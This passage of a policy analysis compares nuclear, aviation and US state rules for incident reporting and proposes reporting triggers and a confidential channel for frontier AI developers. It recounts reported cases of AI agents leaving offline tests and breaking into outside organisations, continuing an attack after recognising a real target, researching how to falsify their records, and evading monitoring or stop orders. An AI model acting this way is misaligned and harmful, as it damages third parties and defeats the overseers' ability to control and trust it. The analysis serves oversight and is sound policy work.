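For most of these events, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* also requires the operator to submit a written report within 60 days of discovery, "regardless of the significance" of the part that started the event. The report must assess the safety consequences, including which other systems could have done the job of the ones that failed. So the operator judges how serious the event was only after the duty to report has begun.

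The rules still require some judgement. One entry covers a plant whose condition is "seriously degraded", and engineers can disagree about what that means. The eight-hour rule for safety systems also exempts a single broken component if a backup in the same system was working, so someone has to decide whether it was. But these judgements are about equipment, and the NRC can check them against the plant's records.

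Some countries instead require reports only for events rated Level 1 or above, so an honest rating mistake can keep an event from the regulator. An operator that counts one safety layer too many may rate a Level 1 event as Level 0, and nobody outside will correct the count. The IAEA points out that plants can learn from Level 0 events too.

### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. A state must promptly notify the IAEA and the countries at risk when an accident has released, or will probably release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The duty does not depend on an INES level, because INES did not exist when the convention was adopted.

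However, the treaty sets no dose or quantity above which a release matters. The state where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it matters, and may be the only one that knows about it. The ruthenium cloud of 2017 crossed most of Europe at concentrations too low to harm anyone, so a government that knew the source could have argued that it had no duty to tell its neighbours. The American list gives an operator far less room to argue that it has no duty to report.

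### "Critical safety incidents" in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, which they define as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The text of the California law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four types:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
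- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk by a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

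If thieves copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft under the first type until somebody got hurt, and by then the authorities might already know.

The states differ mainly in their deadlines. The New York rules below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois rules come from the state senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

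| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, for most provisions |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

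Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

When the reporting clock starts matters as much as how long it runs. In California, a developer still debating whether an event meets the definition can say that it has not yet discovered a critical safety incident. The Illinois wording mostly prevents this, because the clock starts when the developer knows the relevant facts rather than when it concludes that they amount to an incident. New York's law includes both starting points but does not specify which applies if they differ.

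Lawmakers had considered broader triggers. California's earlier bill, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, never became law, but it would have covered a model acting on its own initiative, the theft or escape of weights, and a critical failure of controls, all without requiring harm. The first version of the RAISE Act had a similar definition, but Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with a near copy of SB 53, and legislators won only a few changes, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Both definitions still depended on judgement, because they applied only if an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, or gave evidence that it had, and the developer would have been the first to decide that.

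### Whether the Hugging Face breach met the definition

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the answer should be the same in all three states because their definitions are identical.

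Three of the four types require harm that did not occur. The fourth, deception, has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

1. **The models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.** Arnold and Llerena think this is possible, but the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
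2. **This happened outside a test designed to elicit it.** This is arguably true. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. **The breach showed materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest condition to meet. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which is a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

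METR's August finding that some agents had researched how to falsify their records makes the first condition easier to meet. But METR published it five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, too late to help anyone decide within 15 days. The finding also does little to settle whether the third condition is met.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has risen, without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start. California's form makes this worse by requiring the reasons the incident qualifies, so a developer that isn't sure has to make the case against itself. Otherwise, the developer has to give little more than the date, a short description and whether it was using the model internally.

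One proposal would have developers send brief reports about a wide range of events, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological skills, and security failures. The narrow definitions in today's laws could then determine when a developer owes a more detailed and expensive disclosure. This seems right, because a threshold of 50 casualties might be reasonable for a full investigation but is far too high for a form that takes an hour to fill in.

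### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues built a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried it on ten documented incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses may be?
3. Does it involve an immediate trigger?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
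5. Has harm of a recognised type occurred, and is it "severe" or "catastrophic"?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The immediate triggers are help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft or escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. Any of these leads to escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

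In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that there may be little time to intervene after such an event. A company may know that somebody has stolen its weights but not what the thief is doing with them.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers using Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; pro-Kremlin websites seeding AI training data with disinformation |
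| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked better for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of cause and effect than for harm that built up gradually. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at its peak, and no single image would have counted as severe. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping the images allowed assessors to escalate the case. But neither this case nor the psychological one reached "severe" in any single category, so the decision to escalate seems to have depended on the assessors' view of the total harm, which another team might not have shared.

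Help with a biological or chemical weapon is an immediate trigger, but the assessors discarded the ricin case, apparently because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The question about cause comes before the trigger. If a developer can stop at that question by saying that the AI's role is unproven, the trigger still depends on the developer's judgement. A suspected role should therefore be enough for a first report.

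Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current laws miss incidents:

- **They wait for harm.** Almost every trigger in the EU AI Act and SB 53 requires it. (The study quotes SB 53's whistleblower rules, which also count property damage from stolen weights. The definition that governs reports is narrower.)
- **They assess incidents one at a time.** EU financial firms, by contrast, must add up related computer failures that have the same root cause.
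- **Their thresholds are hard to test.** A developer cannot easily tell from its logs whether it has breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights. SB 53's numbers are clear, but they exclude incidents of moderate severity.
- **They look for events.** Some harms have no beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

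One proposal for ongoing harms is to measure the normal rate and require a report when it rises abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. This would need agreed definitions and data from several developers, and neither exists yet.

The study is small, and the team that designed the criteria also applied them, so it is better evidence of where such rules can fail than of how often they would succeed.

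### Reporting departures from a safety case

An alternative to a common list is to have each developer write down in advance what its model should not be able to do. Ortega (2025) proposed this in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours.

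For example, a developer might claim that its system cannot help someone without hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure. If it then found the system coaching a user through an attack on an electrical substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed. A government agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause and order developers to strengthen their safeguards.

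Ortega argues that this gives staff a clearer test than the OECD's question of whether an event could plausibly lead to harm. It also resembles the American requirement that nuclear plants report when they break their operating limits. But the NRC approves those limits, while a developer would write its own case and have a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would cover more events, but the developer would then have to decide what is unacceptable, which is the kind of question the proposal was meant to avoid.

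The proposal also covers only systems that the public can use, so it would have excluded most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, which were copies of an unreleased prototype.

### A possible list of floors for AI

The triggers below rely as far as possible on facts that can be established from a developer's records. No regulator has adopted them, and the exact deadlines are debatable.

| Observable fact | Deadline for a first report |
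|---|---|
| A model enters a computer system or account belonging to someone outside the company without the owner's permission | 24 hours |
| Model weights leave the storage where the developer's written rules say they must stay | 24 hours |
| Staff order a model to stop, and it is still running ten minutes later | 24 hours |
| Staff confirm that a model gave a user weapons instructions that the developer's own policy forbids | 24 hours |
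| A model reaches an outside network from a test that was meant to be offline | 72 hours |
| A model changes or deletes its own logs, or switches off a monitor, without authorisation | 72 hours |
| The developer decides to tell the public or another authority about a safety incident | 4 hours |

The time limit for reporting would start when an employee first saw evidence of the triggering fact. The developer would have to report even if it thought the event was harmless, and even if it had not released the model. The first report could be a single paragraph, and the developer could give its view of the severity and cause later.

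Several entries restate the study's immediate triggers in terms that are easier to check. People could argue at length over whether an incident was a "loss of control", but logs record how long a model took to stop after it was ordered to. The last entry copies the American rule on news releases. If AI ever gets a common severity scale, the same facts could also set a minimum level, as a death from radiation does under INES.

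### Anthropic's break-ins under the list

The three incidents that Anthropic found in July are a good test of the fixed triggers, because the company's view of the incidents changed so much. Its models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be offline and had broken into three real organisations, and the list of triggers includes both kinds of event.

Anthropic had found all three incidents by 24 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. It would have been due whether the cause was an operational failure, as Anthropic said that month, or recklessness in the models, as it said in September. The regulator would have had the facts five days before the public did, without Anthropic's early interpretation. Under SB 53, by contrast, Anthropic could have argued that it owed no report, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign that the models had deceived the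 company.

The Hugging Face breach would be just as easy to classify, since OpenAI's models had left an isolated test and entered another company's systems.

Other incidents from 2026 fit the list less well. When Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, it used a public form, so it did not enter anything without permission. The list would require a report only once Anthropic decided to tell somebody about the incident. A regulator could add an entry for models that contact public authorities without instructions, but it would probably think of this only after seeing such a case. If the German wiki let anyone post, OpenAI could also say its agents had permission, even though no owner would have agreed to 18,000 messages between machines.

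### Too many reports

A fixed trigger will produce some reports about events that turn out not to matter. How many depends mostly on which fact triggers a report. Of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged for signs of internet access, only a handful contained a serious break-in. Requiring a report for every sign of internet access would give a regulator far more than it could read, but a small team could read the reports if only break-ins triggered them.

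The NRC's rules have exceptions that reduce false alarms. For example, an operator need not report that a safety system started up if this was a planned part of a test. An AI rule could similarly exclude a hacking exercise that the target's owner had agreed to in advance. For some false activations of safety equipment, the operator may telephone instead of submitting a written report.

Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to think it was receiving too many reports. Its *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) changed the rules to cut reports about events "of little or no safety significance". The rules dated from 1983, so the NRC had 17 years of reports to help it decide what it could do without. AI regulators have no such record, so it would be safer for them to start with a list of reportable events that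 is slightly too long. They can see which reports are useless, but not which missing ones would have been useful.

Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the reporting burden by letting developers submit periodic reports on less urgent events and send a simple notice while they are still containing an incident. They also warn that reports achieve little if they stay in a state agency with limited authority. That is a concern in California, where reports go to an emergency office whose main work is not AI.

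### Triggers that go out of date

A list of triggers written for today's agents may not suit the models of 2028. Reactors change more slowly than AI models, yet the NRC has amended its immediate-notification rule many times, most recently in 2023.

California's law has a weaker mechanism. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Those definitions determine who has to report, but the department does not have to consider what counts as a critical safety incident. New York's regulator must suggest changes to the whole act in its annual report, starting in 2028. Arnold and Llerena would go further and let regulators refine the triggers, within narrow limits, without a new law.

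Some triggers will also stay useful longer than others. Entering someone else's computer without permission was a problem long before language models, and it will still be one if developers replace today's agents. A trigger based on a score in a particular hacking test could be useless within a year, once every new model passes.

### Developers who avoid looking

The most serious objection is that a developer cannot report what it has not noticed. If finding a break-in triggers a 24-hour reporting deadline and possibly an investigation, a company has a reason to search its logs less carefully. The earliest of Anthropic's known break-ins happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August. A deadline that starts with discovery would not have produced a report before then.

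Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law also sets minimum requirements for the assessment, a company can avoid the duty by assessing its risks poorly or not at all. They suggest letting developers combine and anonymise some reports, so that the company that looks hardest for incidents does not suffer for it. In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents to the authorities, but this helps only if the victim notices, and the first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed.

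Nuclear operators have less freedom to avoid looking for problems, because their operating limits require them to test safety equipment on a schedule. If a plant misses a test and the equipment is then found not to work, the plant generally has to report that it was running outside those limits. It must also report an event that it discovers up to three years after the event happened.

An AI rule could work similarly. Developers would have to keep the logs of risky tests, search them within 30 days for the facts on the list, and report any search they missed. An inspector could check the dates without reading any transcripts. But the dates would not show whether a search was done well. Anthropic's July search, for example, overlooked a whole set of test runs. To check the quality of a search, the inspector would have to search a random sample of the runs again.

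## Confidential reporting

A list of triggers will miss some useful events. A near miss may not meet any of them, and an engineer who left a connection open by mistake may prefer to fix it quietly. To learn about such events, nuclear power and aviation have reporting channels that are closed to the public. Sometimes the report or the reporter's name is also kept from the regulator.

### Why nuclear power has a second channel

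An INES rating shows the public how serious an event was. An engineer at a similar plant abroad needs details such as which valve stuck, who made it and why the maintenance crew missed the fault. Those details can embarrass a supplier or show a saboteur where a plant is weak. Staff who expect to see their report in a newspaper will also probably be less candid.

Countries therefore send the details to the IAEA's restricted database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). It began in 1980, a decade before INES, and had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. Each country appoints authorised users, who submit its reports and pass on those from other countries. A report describes the event, analyses its cause and sets out the corrective actions and lessons. Most of the events have no INES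 score, so engineers can evidently learn from an event without a score.

The permitted readers include regulators, utilities, plant staff, manufacturers, research institutes and technical universities, according to Bilic Zabric and Zahradka's *International Reporting System for Operating Experience*. The public gets a summary of the lessons every few years. National coordinators also meet to discuss recent events. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Discussing incident reporting systems* describes an autumn 2025 meeting where 35 participants from 23 countries and two international bodies heard more than 20 presentations, partly to work out whether the same events could happen in their own countries.

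The system receives few reports for a world with roughly 440 power reactors. Countries submitted 342 between July 1996 and June 1999 (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019), 258 in 2012–2014 (Nuclear Energy Agency, *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2012–2014*), and 246 in the next three years (PreventionWeb, *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*). The average fell from 114 a year in the first period to 82 in the last. Plants may have become safer, or countries may have become less willing to report, but we cannot tell which from the totals.

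Participation is also uneven. A textbook extract, GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, notes that countries' contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants they operate, and attributes this to "local organization problems". Wheatley and colleagues add that the system collects only the few most significant events. National regulators see more, but thousands of low-level events are known only to the utility. The IAEA has recommended lowering the reporting threshold, because minor events can give warning of serious ones.

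Some of those minor events do reach other operators through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after Chernobyl. Only member utilities that agree to take part can use its database, which receives several thousand reports a year, including some on very minor events. Wheatley and colleagues understand the database to be detailed and of high quality.

WANO gets dozens of times as many reports as the IRS, and its database is closed even to regulators. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, but WANO also accepts much smaller events, so the comparison can't show how many reports would disappear if regulators could read them. American plants keep sending event reports to the NRC even though it publishes them, because the law requires it. Secrecy probably matters most for voluntary reports.

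Confidential reporting also makes it harder for outsiders to find gaps in plants' risk models. Of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010, 30% involved a sequence of events that the plants' own risk models had left out. Wheatley and colleagues could cite that figure because the United States publishes its analyses of near misses. They know of no other country that does, so outsiders cannot tell whether risk models elsewhere have similar gaps.

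### Protection for pilots

The IRS keeps reports from the public, but a plant's own regulator has usually seen them already. American aviation protects reporters from the regulator.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025).

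TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a comparison published by an AI company, describes the terms of confidential aviation reporting. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy. The FAA waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or repeat offenders.

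These exclusions stop people from using a confidential report to escape the consequences of something serious. Accidents have their own investigators and mandatory reports, so the waiver mostly benefits people who made a mistake that hurt nobody.

Copying this design has not always worked. American railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute aviation's success partly to the FAA involving the industry early. A promise of confidentiality may therefore not be enough if companies see little benefit in reporting.

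### Learning or accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that the designer of an AI system has to make:

- whether the goal is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
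- whether to cover safety, security or violations of rights
- whether to include hazards and near misses or only actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report

A reporting system's purpose largely determines the rest of its design. A system meant for learning works best if it accepts reports of near misses, protects the reporter and sends reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. A system meant for accountability usually needs mandatory reports, named companies and a regulator. Few systems are designed for both, because people won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

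Near misses are the main reason to want a learning system. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A system that recorded only major harm would have missed more than 99% of those incidents.

But accountability prevents harm too. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American laws that make companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches. An AI regulator that relied only on goodwill would lose this pressure.

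### Confidential reports to governments

Reports to the EU and California are confidential, but neither offers anything like the FAA's waiver.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential information, and Article 55 extends this protection to information submitted by developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission can still use a report to enforce the Act, but the public may learn very little. For example, the Commission would not give the date on which OpenAI reported the takeover of the German wiki.

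California's SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an anonymised yearly summary that combines the reports, though there will be little to combine if only one or two developers report in a year.

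A developer that reports to either government therefore has less to fear from the press but just as much from the regulator. That is reasonable for serious incidents, which companies should have to report whether or not they want to, but it gives them no reason to volunteer near misses.

SB 53 separately protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. A network engineer who notices strange traffic from a test might not be in this group, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected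 legal violation.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but it will be of limited use to an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work happens.

Whistleblower laws are designed for people who think their employer is doing wrong. They offer little to an engineer who misconfigured a test and wants to warn others, because any wrongdoing would be the engineer's own. Aviation has a confidential reporting system designed for people who want to report their own mistakes, but AI has no equivalent.

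### What developers tell one another

The main channel between developers is an information-sharing agreement that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in March 2025. An industry body runs it, and members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

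A model's escape from a test could fall under the agreement's category of dangerous capabilities, which includes autonomy. But none of the agreement's three categories is specifically for a developer's own failures, such as a monitor that missed an attack. The Forum says sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no examples.

The Forum argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would share less if it did. It also thinks near misses usually belong in voluntary channels. Its members would benefit from lighter reporting rules, but the argument is consistent with what Wei and Heim found in other industries. The Forum's approach becomes a problem only if developers can choose the voluntary channel for an event that the law should require them to report.

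Antitrust law is another reason for caution, since these companies are competitors. The Forum says it designed the agreement to comply. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Exchanging facts about a failed safeguard is very different from agreeing to slow down, but the difference would shrink if developers then agreed to delay their models until everyone had fixed the flaw. A neutral body could reduce the antitrust risk by collecting the reports and sending out the lessons, leaving each company to decide alone how to respond.

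Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a US government plan to bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to exchange information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A company can use this information to defend itself, but cannot learn from it how another developer lost control of an agent.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

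The closest AI equivalent to aviation's system is a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The Exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that keep failing, and recommend fixes.

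Members would have to report an AI system that enters someone else's system without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. According to the draft, quoted in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Members would have to report an event even if the model believed its surroundings were simulated, a requirement that seems aimed at explanations like the one Anthropic gave in July.

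| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| 4 business days | Send a confidential report to the Exchange |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

The 72-hour deadline comes from Cybersecurity Dive, which also notes that legal, security and investigative constraints could limit the public report.

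These deadlines would have changed little for Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic had found the three incidents by Friday 24 July, so its confidential report would have been due on Thursday 30 July, the day it told the public. The Exchange would be more useful for events that a company does not want to publicise. OpenAI's leaders knew about the German wiki weeks before the company said anything, and other developers could have used that time to look for similar behaviour in their own agents.

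An NVIDIA executive told Axios that the Exchange was modelled on NASA's system, and compared an agent's logs to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes up two parts of aviation safety. NASA's system relies on what people choose to write about their own mistakes, while flight recorders are mainly for accident investigators, who can use them even if nobody volunteers a report. The Exchange would ask members for both their own accounts and the recorded data, and they would have to preserve prompts, logs, permissions and credentials.

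It would offer little protection in return, because the draft has no safe harbour for companies that disclose. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* argues that people suing a developer could demand the evidence it had preserved. That worry is partly overstated, because an American company that expects a lawsuit already has to keep relevant records. But a frank analysis of what went wrong, written for the Exchange, would be new, and a company's lawyers would be more reluctant to let it write that than anything else.

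The larger weakness is that the companies with the most to report haven't joined. The alliance had more than 120 organisations by early August, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Another NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", which is less impressive without those companies. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, could have reported it, but didn't have the models' transcripts.

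SAFE was still a proposal when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still lists SAFE as a request for comments, and as of early December there is no sign that anyone has adopted it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body also collected incident reports, the industry could end up with two exchanges, each missing some of the incidents.

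### Whether rivals would share

Nuclear operators have strong reasons to help one another. Many run reactors of the same design, so a faulty valve at one plant is a reason for the others to check theirs. They also suffer from one another's accidents. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close its reactors, and Japan's reactors stood idle for years, including those the tsunami hadn't hit. And a French utility can explain to a Korean one how it fixed a pump without losing customers to it.

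AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the details of their models. This is part of why Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's voluntary approach would work for AI developers. They also point out that unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, and AI companies have almost no unions.

The contrast is real, but it depends on the lesson. If a model attacks outsiders because of how it was trained, a useful report might reveal training methods, and a developer will resist writing it. But Anthropic's July incidents began with a misunderstanding with a contractor about whether a test was offline, which Anthropic could explain to every rival without revealing anything sensitive. Developers also use some of the same software and may hire the same contractors, who could report problems themselves.

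AI developers also suffer from one another's failures, though less than nuclear operators do. The nonprofits that sued in November named five companies, not just those whose models had broken into something. But a developer may still hope to win customers from a rival with a bad record, so this shared interest is unlikely to produce an AI equivalent of WANO without pressure from governments, insurers or large customers.

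Some of aviation's conditions would also need changing. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule loses protection. If that condition covered a model's own actions, it could exclude the case in which Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. The test should be whether the developer's staff intended the incident, since they decide whether to report it. Excluding repeat offenders would be too strict for a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests. It would make more sense to exclude a developer that had reported the same fault before and not fixed it.

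### What should be public

Critics of secrecy rightly argue that a rating that is too low can stand forever if only the rater and its friends can see the evidence. The opposing argument, that publicity suppresses reports, is best supported for individuals. Wei and Heim list fear of identification and reprisal among the main reasons people do not report. The argument is weaker for companies under an enforced legal duty to report, as the NRC's public reports show.

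Both arguments can be right about different information. The public needs to know that an event happened, what it affected and how serious it was. It rarely needs the name of the engineer who made the mistake, and publishing the exact method of an escape could help attackers. A two-track system could divide the information like this:

| | Public track | Learning track |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Anything that meets a fixed trigger | Near misses, failed safeguards and unexplained behaviour |
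| Who reports | The developer | Developers, employees, contractors, testers and customers |
| Who receives reports | A regulator | A body with no power to punish |
| What it holds | Dates, models, effects, the severity rating, the reasons for it and whether a reviewer agreed | Transcripts, causes, staff accounts and fixes that failed |
| What is published | Basic facts and the rating, promptly | Lessons and totals, without names |
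| Legal consequences | Penalties for late, missing or false reports | No penalty based on an honest report |

A developer must not be able to hide a serious event by reporting it on the learning track. If a model broke into another company's systems, the developer would have to file a public-track report with the regulator, regardless of what it had said in confidence. The regulator could not demand the confidential report, but it could collect the same facts from the developer's logs.

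The learning body could also help catch bad ratings. Its staff would see the detailed evidence behind many publicly rated events, so they could re-rate a sample and publish how often they thought the official level was too low.

Removing names will protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and anyone in the field would recognise a report about 1,200 agents attacking a model-sharing website. The learning body could wait until it had several similar reports and publish them together. When other developers need a warning at once, as they sometimes do, it could tell them what precaution to take, such as immediately checking that their offline tests really are offline, without describing the incident.
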